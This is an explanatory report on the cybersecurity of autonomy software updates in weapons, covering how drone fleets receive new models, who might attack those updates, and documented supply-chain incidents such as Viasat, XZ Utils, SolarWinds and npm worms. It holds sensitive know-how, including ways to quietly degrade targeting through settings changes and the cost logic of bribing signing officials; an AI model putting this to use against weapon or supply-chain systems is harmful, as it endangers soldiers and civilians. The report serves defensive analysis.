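# Cybersecurity of frequently updated autonomy software in weapons

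## How does new software reach a weapon already in service?

An autonomous weapon can choose its own targets and attack them after someone has switched it on, with no more input from a person. This definition follows US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which has set American policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, points out that the definition depends on the human's role in choosing targets and doesn't specify a type of machine. A drone can meet it, and CSIS would also count a program that directs many drones.

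Few weapons now in use plainly fit the definition. CSIS wrote in 2026 that nobody had fielded a drone able to handle a whole mission alone, from planning the route to choosing how to strike, though the same paper describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. On 5 December Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reported that drones with autonomous guidance had struck Kyiv three days earlier, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* (Altman, 2026) quotes an officer of the First Corps Azov, a Ukrainian National Guard formation that hunts Russian supply trucks. The officer said that the AI on the corps's drones can recognise and engage a target without an operator, but that policy leaves the decision to a person. A policy and perhaps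 a single setting separate such a drone from an autonomous weapon. The software is much the same, so the update history of supervised drones is relevant to autonomous ones too.

### What the software consists of

Autonomy software is the set of programs and trained models that let a weapon perceive, navigate, choose actions and, in some systems, select targets. An operating system forms the lowest layer and allocates the processor, memory and storage. Drivers connect it to the camera, radio and motors. Developers also include third-party libraries, which are code written by outsiders for tasks such as decoding video. A perception model turns each camera frame into labelled boxes with confidence scores ("truck, 87 percent"), and a planner works out the route and manoeuvres. Mission settings specify the permitted area, time limits and target types. The weapon-release logic checks that every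 condition for a strike is met before the warhead can arm. These conditions may include a person's approval.

CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) describes a small drone module that the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells for about $50 to $100. It contains a camera and a small computer that runs one algorithm to track the target, another to fly the drone, and a neural network to update the target's outline as it moves. Another Ukrainian company, ZIR System, uses ArduPilot, an autopilot whose source code anyone can read and reuse. Ukrainian engineers reuse such code because it is quick and cheap, which often matters more for an expendable drone than the benefits of custom code.

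A container is a package that holds a program and the files it needs. It runs apart from other programs but on the same kernel, the core of the operating system. Model weights are the learned numbers, often millions of them, that determine how a trained model behaves. A changed model is harder to inspect than a changed program because nobody can read weights line by line and follow what they do, as a programmer can with code.

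An update may change code, a model or settings. New code might fix a camera driver that stops responding in cold weather. A new model replaces the weights and can leave the code unchanged. New settings change only values, such as the search area or the score at which a drone reports a truck. Even a tiny settings file can have a large effect. If someone lowers the required score from 80 percent to 50, the same model will correctly report more trucks but also mistake more other objects for trucks.

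### One update, from end to end

A hypothetical fleet has 1,000 strike drones, each with a daylight camera, a small onboard computer and a radio link. A depot holds 600 of them, and units near the front hold the other 400. The enemy paints black and white stripes on its trucks, and the drones' perception model, trained on pictures of plain green ones, stops recognising them.

In June 2026, RFE/RL reported that Russian forces had begun painting vivid stripes on trucks to confuse Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told the outlet that the paint makes a vehicle look unlike anything in the images used to train the drones' model. He said the remedy is to retrain the model on thousands of pictures of painted vehicles, after which the enemy can change the paint.

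Crews first collect images of striped trucks from their own drones, reconnaissance aircraft and the internet, and people draw a box around each truck and label it. Ukraine does this on a national scale. According to CSIS, a Ministry of Defence team called Avengers keeps a large common dataset under fixed labelling rules and lets vetted companies train models on selected parts of it inside a protected environment. The team also holds back a separate set of images for testing, which show vehicles in unusual colours, in bushes and under anti-drone nets.

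The developers of the invented fleet then train the model by adjusting its existing weights on a mixture of old and new pictures, since a model trained for a week only on stripes may get worse at recognizing plain green. To build the update, a server combines the new weights with the code that loads them, adds the libraries, converts everything into a form that the drone's processor can run, and packs it into a container.

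Testing moves from cheap to expensive, starting with the held-back images, then simulation, a drone's computer on a bench, and finally flight. Testers have to look at more than striped trucks. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that an algorithm trained on military buses must not apply what it has learned to school buses. A model that has learned "stripes" instead of "truck with stripes" would score well on the new pictures but might then pick out a shop awning.

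Once the developers are satisfied with the test results, they have the file signed. A computer works out the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change, and an official uses a secret key to produce a digital signature from that hash. Every drone holds the matching public key, which lets it check that the holder of the secret key approved the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the model works well.

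How the new software is delivered depends on where the drone is. Over-the-air delivery, by radio or network link, suits the 400 drones near the front, provided the link works. If the new model takes up 50 megabytes and the link carries one megabit a second, one transfer takes almost seven minutes, and 400 transfers in turn over one shared link take about 44 hours. Broadcasting to many drones at once would shorten this, and a five-kilobyte settings file would take only a fraction of a second to send. In the depot, a technician can connect a laptop to each drone by cable. At ten minutes per drone, 600 drones take 100 hours of work, or ten hours for ten technicians. Removable media, such as memory cards, reach units that have no network at all, but copies multiply and headquarters soon loses track of who has which version. A cruder method, which the Ukrainian modules make practical, is to replace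 the drone's small computer with one that already has the new software on it.

Drones should install updates on the ground. Each drone checks the signature, writes the new version into spare storage beside the old one, restarts, and runs a self-test. If the test succeeds, the drone reports the new version number. If it fails, the drone restarts from the old copy. After two days, say, 940 drones have confirmed the new model, 25 have fallen back to the old one, and 35 have not answered. Those 35 may have broken radios, be packed away in storage, or have been destroyed. The fleet may now be running both versions, so a commander should not plan a mission on the assumption that all 1,000 drones will recognise stripes.

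Sometimes an update has to be reversed. If crews find that the new model reports civilian lorries with patterned tarpaulins, headquarters can send a signed order to return to the previous version. The order travels over the same links as the update and fails to reach some of the same drones. It also restores the old version's flaws, including its failure to recognise stripes.

### Why the updates come so often

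Camouflage is only one cause. The Azov officer told Altman that a satellite navigation signal can work today and be useless in a month, and that the same happens to radio frequencies once the enemy jams them. In three months, he said, everything can change, from navigation to control. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months* carried a similar warning from Ukraine's military in September 2026. Both warnings come from people with an interest in faster supply, but the history of one American drone supports what they say. The Skydio X2, a reconnaissance drone designed to US military requirements from the early 2010s, used fixed frequencies and struggled against Russian jamming in 2022. Skydio's staff had made more than 30 trips to Ukraine by 2024, CSIS reports. New software alone can't fix every weakness, and the company used what they learned in a new aircraft, the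 X10D.

Military lawyers have started to plan for much shorter intervals. *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, published by the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war institute at West Point, describes a scenario discussed at a symposium in May 2025. An enemy puts tires on its tanks, the sensors of autonomous weapons no longer recognise them, and the other side needs a software update, possibly within hours. Because this was a discussion exercise, that timeframe reflects what the military would need, not how long a real update was measured to take.

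Not every new paint scheme justifies a new model. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, lists reasons the stripes may not work. They make a truck more conspicuous to anyone watching the video, and infrared cameras may not register them. Drone software could also be trained to look for the pattern, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like it. Newdick also recalls a warning from Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, that programmers could spend a lot of time on such a problem and gain little once the next pattern appeared. For a few days, the commander of the hypothetical fleet might do better to leave the software unchanged and tell the operators to look for stripes.

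### Documented cycles in Ukraine

The best-documented update cycle in the war is for a sensor network rather than a weapon. Zvook uses microphone stations, which cost about $500 each, to listen for drones and cruise missiles over roughly 20,000 square kilometres of Ukraine. CSIS reports that when a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to record enough of its sound to train a model, and then updates the stations' software remotely. CSIS gives no time for training, testing or delivery, so the full cycle is longer than a week by an unknown amount. The stations also operate in easier conditions than drones, because they stay in place and the enemy seldom captures one.

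Less has been published about weapons. CSIS found that Ukrainian engineers frequently retrain target-recognition models on fresh combat data to keep up with decoys and camouflage, but it doesn't give the interval between retrainings. When RFE/RL asked about the striped trucks, a spokesperson for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology initiative, said both sides were adapting continuously but declined to give specifics. Nobody has published whether a drone's model was retrained to find the stripes, or how long any retraining took.

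The available dates mostly concern hardware. Azov began testing longer-range strike drones in early winter and was flying them in combat about a month later, in January or February 2026, the officer told Altman. Changes including satellite terminals and modified engines extended the drones' range from 50 kilometres to as much as 250. Units make these modifications themselves, and the officer thinks every unit should have its own drone laboratory. This speeds up modifications but complicates software updates. If ten units have each rewired their share of the hypothetical fleet, the developers who tested the new model on a standard drone have not tested it on the drones that will carry it. ZIR's experience suggests how much delay this can cause, since fitting its recognition kit to a new type of drone takes from several weeks to a month because each type needs adjustments by hand.

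The software company Auterion told Janes, the defence publisher, that its add-on computer turns a manually flown drone into a "software defined weapon", but this is the maker's description rather than a result in use. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* counts more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision already in combat use and more than 200 companies that make AI-enabled drones. These figures are evidence of wide use, but they don't measure how well the AI works or how often anyone replaces it. Operating conditions can also spoil a good demonstration. The Kyiv Independent watched a cheap attack drone follow images from a reconnaissance aircraft towards a parked car until light rain blurred its camera and sent it off course.

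The HX-2, a strike drone from the German company Helsing, shows how hard it is to settle such questions from outside. Bloomberg reported in January 2026, citing an internal German military presentation, that Kyiv had paused further orders because of faults in field trials and missing AI components. Helsing called the document unapproved and unverified, according to The Defense Post's *Helsing Disputes Reports Ukraine Paused HX-2 Drone Orders*. Helsing (2026) said that the drone had succeeded in frontline tests, was approved for combat and was reaching Ukraine at several hundred a month. DW later visited a crew flying the HX-2 in the Donbas who liked its speed and whose commander praised it as hard to shoot down. Neither the praise nor the delivery figures show whether AI components were missing.

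### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. In April 2024, the Air Force chose Anduril to build prototypes, and its YFQ-44A made its first semi-autonomous flight 556 days later, according to the company release in ASDNews' *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software from Anduril* (2026). A competing prototype, General Atomics' YFQ-42A, flew for four hours in February 2026 using mission software from Collins Aerospace, while a person on the ground gave high-level commands, according to the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026).

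On 24 February Anduril's aircraft flew to a set point and completed a series of test tasks under Hivemind, a program from the company Shield AI. Without landing, it then repeated them under Anduril's own program, Lattice. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* explains that such swaps are possible because a common Air Force architecture separates mission software from the software that keeps the aircraft safely in the air. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme, said the aim was to respond to operators "every single day".

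The flight showed that two companies' programs can take turns on one aircraft. Engineers had presumably loaded both before take-off, so the flight did not test sending new code to a jet in the air. Helfrich's "every single day" describes a plan for working with operators, and the Air Force has not attached an update interval to it. The 556 days measure how long Anduril took to develop an aircraft, not how long it takes to change one already in service. These were prototypes, and Anduril's release lists weapons integration among the work still to come. The Air Force still asked for nearly $1 billion in April 2026 to buy the first batch.

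The Pentagon wants the same speed elsewhere. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, with a target date of October 2027, and an interim team that will link operators and entrepreneurs in fast cycles of adaptation (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### How weapons differ from phones and cars

Weapons can take updates over the air in much the same way as phones and cars. But a phone that misses an update will probably find a network the next day, while a drone near the front may not. Ukrainian long-range drones have to cross a belt of jamming about 60 kilometres wide along the border, CSIS reports, and target recognition has to run on board because links fail so often. In practice, the last dependable time to update a drone is before launch.

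An enemy is also more likely to capture and examine a weapon than a phone. Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* reported in May 2026 that Russian forces had taken apart a Hornet, a US-made strike drone, and had the hardware but not the working software. Militarnyi's *American Hornet* notes that they have collected and examined many downed Hornets, so they have had many chances to try again. Ukrainian makers encrypt their onboard software for this reason, and one widely used targeting module needs a PIN before each mission. Designers of the invented fleet should likewise assume that the enemy will one day read whatever a drone stores. A drone can safely store a public key, but if all 1,000 drones share a secret key, capturing one could compromise the whole fleet.

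Secrecy also prevents friendly researchers from looking for flaws. The Azov officer would not name some of the corps's communication systems because Russia had not yet obtained one, and the Hornet's maker, Perennial Autonomy, does not publish even general specifications. Independent researchers routinely buy phones and cars to look for flaws in how they accept updates, but they cannot do this with a Hornet.

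A reusable aircraft, as the Collaborative Combat Aircraft should be, may fly for many years, and throughout that time somebody has to maintain its software libraries, guard its signing keys and keep its build tools working. A one-way drone may last a single flight. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said Ukraine had used that many in three months, or roughly 110 a day. At that rate, the hypothetical fleet of 1,000 would be gone in nine days, only slightly longer than the week Zvook's team spends on recordings alone. Most of the drones that needed the new model would have flown without it, and the update would mainly matter to the next 1,000, which could receive it at the factory.

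## Who would attack the updates, and what has happened so far?

The channel that delivers a new model to 1,000 drones could also deliver a harmful one, if the drones accept it. An attacker could target the developers' computers, the server that builds the update, the official who signs it or the link that carries it, without breaking into any drone. Some of these targets are much easier to reach than a drone near the front.

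### The attackers and their aims

A hostile state has the most to gain and the widest reach. Its intelligence service can spend months inside a developer's network, listen to the radio link and take apart captured drones, as Russia has done with the Hornet. An insider already has access that an outsider would have to gain. In the hypothetical fleet, this could be a programmer, someone who labels pictures of trucks, the official with the signing key or a technician in the depot. Criminals mostly want money, and they are more likely to get into a contractor's office computers than into anything classified. But if they locked the build server and demanded a ransom, the drones would go without updates. A supplier under pressure from its own government can sign a harmful update with its genuine key, without having to break in. It can also stop sending updates, as happened to Ukraine's F-16 fighters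 when Washington briefly suspended software support in March 2025.

*An Achilles Heel of Today's Armed Forces* (Paulus, 2025), a study for the Berlin research institute SWP, counts as insiders disgruntled employees, companies that a foreign government takes over, and subcontractors' staff whose home country can compel them to disclose what they know. It cites a 2024 report in The Telegraph that Belarusian engineers had built software for Britain's nuclear submarines. The report is evidence that the engineers had access to the software, but not that they tampered with it.

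What an attacker does with this access depends on their goal. A spy would copy the software or the data that the drones send back, and would prefer everything to keep working. An attacker who wants to disable the fleet needs only one file that stops the drones from starting, but the owner would notice at once. Making the drones worse at finding targets is harder to notice. If someone raised the score required to report a truck from 80 percent to 99, the drones would fly past most trucks, and crews might blame the stripes or the rain. The most serious attack would make drones strike the wrong vehicles or their own side. It is probably also the hardest, since the attacker has to understand how the weapon picks targets and get the change past the testers.

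Spying through suppliers is well documented. In the Cloud Hopper campaign of the 2010s, hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security broke into cloud companies and used those companies' access to reach their customers. One target was Huntington Ingalls Industries, the largest military shipbuilder in the United States, which builds nuclear-powered submarines. Russia's foreign intelligence service later entered US government systems, including some at the Department of Defense, through updates from the software company SolarWinds. Both campaigns involved contractors' or government networks, not weapons.

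Published cases also include sabotage of a satellite network and of a system for modifying drones. None of the incidents that Paulus describes involves a weapon with degraded aim or a weapon turned on the wrong target. She also knows of no publicly disclosed case in which criminals reached a military target through its software supply chain for money. She suggests that armed forces may be better protected than other victims and less willing to pay ransoms, and adds that such incidents often stay secret. The public record therefore gives only a minimum number of incidents, and nobody outside government can tell how much higher the true number is.

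### Four kinds of risk and three routes

A software supply chain comprises all the code, tools, companies and people that contribute to a piece of software before it reaches its user. Paulus sorts the risks that come through it into four categories:

- third-party attacks, in which an outsider breaks into one member of the chain to reach another further down
- insider attacks, by someone who already belongs to the chain
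- inadvertent mistakes, such as the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed about 8.5 million computers in 2024
- lack of maintenance, when a supplier stops providing updates

Half of these categories can occur without an attacker. An owner who guards only against enemies could still lose a fleet because a programmer makes a careless mistake or a supplier goes bankrupt.

Attackers can use the software supply chain in three ways. They can alter the finished product, when it is installed or through a later update. They can alter a component, such as the third-party library that decodes a drone's video. Paulus considers this harder to detect because the attacker never has to enter the vendor's systems. Or they can abuse a service provider's access to its customers' systems, as the Cloud Hopper hackers did. Some experts would exclude this last route because the software itself may remain unchanged.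 Paulus includes it because the resulting incidents are similar and often call for the same defences.

Her accounts of past incidents come from published sources. Her recommendations draw on more than 65 interviews and a workshop with international experts, particularly where no armed force had relevant experience to compare. Such a study can show how an attack might spread and what specialists would do about it, but it can't show how likely a particular fleet is to suffer one.

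Paulus thinks weapons are becoming more exposed to attack. Many large weapons still have few connections to other systems, which protects them somewhat. Armed forces now want to link these weapons together and change what they do with new software instead of new hardware, and every new connection gives an attacker another possible way in.

### The Viasat modems, February 2022

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, tens of thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe stopped working. They used KA-SAT, a satellite broadband network owned by the American company Viasat. The modems were part of a consumer service, but as with a drone fleet, whoever controlled the management network could send commands to many of them at once.

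According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), published five weeks later, modems inside Ukraine began to flood the network with traffic shortly after 03:00 UTC, which made it hard for other modems to stay online. As staff forced these modems off, new ones took their place. From about 04:15, large numbers of modems across Europe dropped off the network over some 45 minutes and did not try to reconnect.

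The attacker had got in through a badly configured VPN appliance, a device that lets authorised staff reach an internal network from outside, and then moved to the part of the network that manages the modems. From there, the attacker sent the modems legitimate management commands that overwrote key data in their memory. Aerospace America reports that two independent investigations, one by a laboratory at Johns Hopkins University and one by the security researcher Ruben Santamarta, reached the same conclusion about the point of entry.

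The attack disabled most of the active modems in Ukraine. A factory reset could repair them, but Viasat often found it quicker to send new ones and had shipped nearly 30,000 by the end of March. A drone fleet might recover even more slowly. If each drone took ten minutes, as assumed for a cable update, ten technicians would need almost 17 hours to restore all 1,000, and units near the front would first have to bring their drones back.

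Sources disagree about whether this was an attack on updates. Paulus writes that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, hijacked Viasat's update mechanism and sent the harmful software as an automatic update. Viasat wrote that it had no evidence that anyone had used or compromised its normal update processes, or tampered with the modems' software. The company had the best view of its own network, but it also had a commercial interest in defending its update system, and its investigation was still under way when it wrote this. Paulus draws on later work, including a 2025 conference paper about the incident. Part of the disagreement could be about the meaning of "update", since an outsider might reasonably use the word for a remote command that changes a modem's memory.

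A weapon designer needs to know which account is right. Strict update checks might have stopped a false update. But if management commands did the damage, a drone that checked every update perfectly could still execute a command to erase its own memory, unless it checked such commands just as strictly.

CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)* records that Britain, the United States and the European Union attributed the attack to Russia on 10 May 2022, and that Russia has repeatedly denied conducting offensive cyber operations. The effect on the fighting is unknown. Paulus presumes that the target was the Ukrainian military, which relied on Viasat for battlefield communication but also had Starlink service. Viasat maintains that the government customers it managed directly were unaffected.

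### The Russian drone firmware, 2024 and 2025

A case from July 2025 comes closer to involving a weapon. A Russian volunteer group, Russian Hackers for the Front, writes "1001", a replacement for the factory software on DJI drones, the Chinese-made consumer quadcopters that both armies fly. The replacement removes limits on height and distance, allows flight without GPS, and turns off the identification signal that detection equipment uses to find the drone. These drones are not autonomous weapons, but they are used in combat, and someone has to distribute the software they depend on.

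The group doesn't publish 1001. Soldiers take a drone to a service centre, where staff install the software from a special laptop, called a terminal, that receives new versions from the group's servers. Shakirov writes in *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network* that this was apparently meant to keep the software from civilians and Ukrainians. By August 2024, more than 400 centres offered 1001.

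The group itself announced that unidentified hackers had breached its servers, shown false messages on the terminals and then shut the system down, according to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*. It told centres to disconnect their terminals as a precaution. The breach itself is credible because a victim has little reason to invent something so embarrassing.

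Its denial that anyone altered the firmware deserves more caution. The developers at first called the risk "extremely low". Shakirov reports that they later checked the firmware installed during the week before the attack and found no changes. Neither he nor The Record mentions an outside check, and an intruder present for longer than a week could have altered earlier versions. The attackers' behaviour fits the denial, though. They put a message on the terminals, whereas someone who had secretly planted a flaw in thousands of drones would have had good reason to keep quiet.

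Nobody has published a measurement of the attack's effect on the fighting. Shakirov estimates that each day of the pause could have delayed the conversion of 500 to 560 drones. He based this on the group's own totals, which rose from 100,000 modified drones in August 2024 to 200,000 in March 2025 and 250,000 at the end of May. Sam Bendett, an analyst, has questioned the group's numbers, and outsiders can't verify them. Even if they are right, a week's pause would have delayed the conversion of 3,500 to about 3,900 drones without destroying any. Centres could have caught up later or used other software, and drones that already carried 1001 should have kept flying.

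Ukraine had claimed a similar success in February 2024. Kyiv Post relayed a statement by Ukrainian military intelligence that its hackers had breached the software Russian forces used to adapt DJI drones. According to the statement, servers used to tell friend from foe stopped working, and Russian troops could no longer access their drones, configure control panels or stream video to command posts.

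Shakirov describes less damage. He says the target was the COS Project, a different volunteer effort that makes software for drone controllers and monitors, and that users could not update their controllers through its servers. The attackers apparently flooded the servers with traffic, which does not require breaking into them, though he leaves open whether they did anything else. Ukraine's military intelligence and volunteer IT Army both took credit. It seems likely that people lost access to updates, but the claim that Russian forces lost control of drones in flight comes from only one side.

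Nobody publicly claimed responsibility for the 2025 attack at the time. Shakirov thought it was reasonable to guess that a Ukrainian intelligence agency was behind it. In both cases, the known damage was to the supply of updates, and there is no public evidence that a drone ever received a harmful update.

### What auditors found in American weapons

These attacks hit a commercial network and two volunteer projects, but tests have also found weaknesses in weapons from large defence programmes. The United States publishes more about its own weapons than most countries do. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed cyber tests of weapons under development. According to HSToday's *Defense Dept. Just Beginning to Grapple with Scale of Weapon-Systems Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*, testers took control of systems with fairly simple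 tools and largely went unnoticed, partly because of poor passwords. ITPro's *US military weapons systems found to have vulnerabilities* adds that some officials discounted the test results because they believed their systems were secure. These findings are now eight years old, so they describe past weaknesses and not necessarily current ones.

Three years later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) found more cyber testing than before, but three of the five programmes it examined had signed contracts without any cybersecurity requirements. The Pentagon had already warned in its guidance that "if it is not in the contract, do not expect to get it." The Army published guidance on cybersecurity in contracts in 2022. Navy officials told GAO in May 2026 that they expected to finish theirs, which will also cover the Marine Corps, by the end of fiscal year 2028, more than seven years after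 GAO recommended it.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) is the newest audit and the most relevant to weapons that change quickly, though it covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programmes and so excludes cheap drones. It found that fewer major programmes than a year earlier had carried out cyber assessments before key decisions. Among programmes on a faster track, which should deliver a prototype or a usable weapon within five years, only four of 19 had completed or planned the recommended assessments in time, compared with three of 12 the year before. The project to replace the B-52 bomber's radar will run two important cyber tests only after production begins, when flaws cost more to fix.

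Most programmes also lacked a strategy for "zero trust", the principle that a network should check every user and device, including those already inside it. Viasat's attacker got past a single weak point and then moved through a trusted management network. Some programmes explained that their weapon had no network connection, but this offers limited protection when technicians install updates from laptops. Paulus cites Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, as proof that an attack can reach isolated machines.

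The Pentagon's test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), assessed the survivability of 12 systems in fiscal year 2025. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rated six survivable, two partly survivable and four not survivable, mainly because of cyber vulnerabilities. Only 30 percent had passed over the previous nine years, but 12 systems are too few to establish a trend, and some tests put networks or subsystems off limits to the cyber testers. DOT&E also recommends cyber assessments of software factories, the shared sets of tools with which developers build and test code, and of the relevant supply chains. Testing only the finished weapon could miss an attacker who already has access to the software factory where its next update will be built.

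In separate exercises on military networks, DOT&E's red teams, specialists who play the enemy, are finding it harder to get in and stay there. But units have moved more of their missions onto shared cloud services and other common infrastructure, so a single break-in can now affect several missions.

Fewer people now oversee this testing. In May 2025 the defense secretary ordered the office to cut its civilian staff and drop functions that the law did not require, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). GAO concluded that the cuts limit the "depth and breadth" of the oversight the office can provide, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The limits apply both to major programmes and to those on the faster track, which the Pentagon increasingly uses.

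### Would a bomb or a bribe be cheaper?

An enemy may not bother with a cyberattack even if defences are weak. Paulus points out that a spy or saboteur may find it easier to pay an insider, and that in war, destroying an enemy position with explosives is often cheaper and faster.

How well this holds depends on how many weapons share an update channel. Suppose, using invented figures, that the enemy spends $5,000 to shoot down one drone and would need $2 million to prepare an attack on the updates. If a harmful update disabled the 940 drones that installed the last one, it would save the enemy the $4.7 million needed to shoot them down. The attack would be worth trying if its chance of success were above about 43 percent. If those drones were divided equally among ten units, each with its own software, keys and servers, the enemy would have to break into each unit separately. One success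 would disable 94 drones and save only $470,000, so a $2 million attack could never pay for itself. The cost of an attack could fall, however, especially as AI systems learn to carry out cyberattacks.

Bombardment still works better in some situations. One missile might destroy most of the 600 drones in the depot. An intrusion may also take too long. If the fleet flies one-way missions at the rate reported for the Hornet, all 1,000 drones will be gone in nine days, long before a patient intruder has finished preparing. Such an intruder would do better to attack the factory or the build server, which will also supply every later batch.

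But a cyberattack can secretly spoil a drone's aim or turn it against its owner, which explosives can't do. The Viasat operation also disabled modems across the European Union in under an hour, and Russia could not have bombed them without attacking countries it was not at war with.

Bribery may be the cheapest way to carry out a cyberattack. A corrupt technician in the depot can tamper with the drones on the bench, but a corrupt official with the signing key can approve a harmful update that reaches the whole fleet through a shared channel, so the official is worth a far larger bribe. Requiring a second official's approval would at least force the enemy to corrupt two people.

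## Can an exploit hidden in a third-party library reach a weapon?

An exploit hidden in a third-party library could reach a weapon in a software update. An exploit is code or data that takes advantage of a flaw, and much of the code in an update comes from third-party libraries, also called dependencies. If the update already contains harmful code when the official with the signing key receives it, an enemy doesn't have to bribe that official. There is no public case of this happening. Recent attacks on libraries have mostly hit programmers' computers and build servers, and a similar attack on the computers used to build a drone fleet's software would still be serious.

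### How one product comes to contain 500 components

Developers seldom write a whole product themselves. They can combine their own code with components bought from another company or taken free from a public repository such as GitHub. Paulus notes that existing components make up most of the code in many programs. A developer who takes free code usually has no contract with the people who wrote it and often doesn't know who they are.

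Library authors also reuse code. Suppose the developers of the hypothetical fleet choose 20 libraries for jobs such as decoding video and reading navigation signals. If each library depends on four others, and each of those depends on another five, the drone's software contains 20 + 80 + 400 = 500 components, only 20 of which the developers chose. Real libraries often share components, which lowers the total but also means that one flaw can affect many libraries at once.

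Just Security's *Hiding in Plain Sight* gives a more realistic example. A drone's camera images might first go through OpenCV, a free library for processing images, and then through a machine-learning framework that relies on hundreds of other components. A company that copies and adapts such a project also takes on everything the project depends on. Some components have a single maintainer, who reviews changes and publishes new versions, and Paulus points out that this person may do the work as a hobby. If the maintainer quits, the company selling the finished product may not notice.

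### Accidental and planted flaws

Many flaws are accidental. Sugg's *Inside the Drone Software Supply Chain* cites version 1.0 of MAVLink, a protocol that drones and their ground stations use to exchange messages. That version couldn't check who had sent a message, so an attacker with access to the link could impersonate the operator and send commands. ArduPilot, the autopilot that ZIR System uses in its drones, relies on MAVLink, although later versions of the protocol can authenticate messages. An enemy can exploit a mistake like this without planting anything if it finds the flaw before the developers fix it.

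Planting a flaw takes more patience. XZ Utils, a free set of data compression tools, is included in most Linux systems. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending its maintainer useful improvements. Jia Tan gradually earned the right to approve changes and publish new versions, and in February 2024 released one with a backdoor, a hidden way past normal access controls. Jia Tan had disguised part of the harmful code as test data and put the instructions that activated it in the downloadable release but not in the public source code. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins loads XZ's library, so anyone with a particular secret key could have run commands on those machines.

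About five weeks later Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking roughly half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ and reported the backdoor before it reached the stable Linux versions that most organisations use. Just Security notes that automated security tools had missed it.

Many drone computers run Linux, so an attack like the XZ backdoor could put harmful code on one. That backdoor would have been useless on a drone that doesn't accept remote logins, but an enemy could plant code better suited to drones. Crews might not notice a half-second delay, like the one that exposed the XZ backdoor, in a drone that flies only once.

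### Hijacked accounts

Stealing a trusted maintainer's account is much quicker than spending three years becoming a maintainer. On 31 March 2026, attackers took over the account of an axios maintainer. Axios is a library that programs use to fetch data from the web. The attackers published two harmful versions on npm, the main public repository for JavaScript code. Each version installed a hidden component that tried to download more malware. According to Help Net Security's *North Korean hackers linked to Axios npm supply chain compromise* (2026), the attackers were probably North Koreans looking for money.

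Cisco Talos' *Axios npm supply chain incident* reports that the harmful versions were available for about three hours. People download axios up to 100 million times a week. At a steady rate, that would be about 1.8 million downloads in three hours, though many of them would have been older, safe versions.

On 4 August 2026, an attacker took over the GitHub account of the maintainer of keyv, a data-storage library with more than 150 million weekly downloads. The attacker added harmful code to the project, and the project's automated release process published it. The code, called ChainDrop, was a worm, meaning a program that spreads by itself. It searched infected computers for passwords and access keys, then used them to publish infected versions of other packages. Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, counted 444 infected packages and 2,212 infected versions in under four hours. Two days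 later, CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) reported more than 1,300 versions, so the exact scale is uncertain. ChainDrop descends from Shai-Hulud, a worm that the blog post *TanStack and the provenance gap* traces to September 2025.

ChainDrop ran while a package was installing and left the library's normal code unchanged. A drone that receives a finished container never installs packages from npm, so the worm probably couldn't have run on it. But the fleet's build server does install packages, and ChainDrop could have stolen any access keys stored there. An intruder with those keys might then tamper with the next update directly. The worm would have threatened only teams that use JavaScript, which is more common in websites than in flight software, but a drone developer might use JavaScript for an operator's control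 screen or for tools that help build the update.

### Corrupted build systems

In the SolarWinds attack, Russian intruders put harmful code into Orion, a network-monitoring program, without changing the source code its programmers had saved. The intruders had entered SolarWinds' network by September 2019 and later placed a program on the server that built Orion. When a build began, this program replaced one source file with a harmful version, then restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds signed the finished product with its genuine key and, from March 2020, distributed it as a normal update.

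Up to 18,000 customers installed the update. The hidden code stayed dormant for up to two weeks before contacting the intruders, who picked a much smaller number of victims to spy on. The operation stayed secret until December, when the security company FireEye investigated a break-in on its own network. As Paulus notes, the update reached the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons stockpile, but the Department of Energy, to which the agency belongs, said at the time that the malware had affected only business networks.

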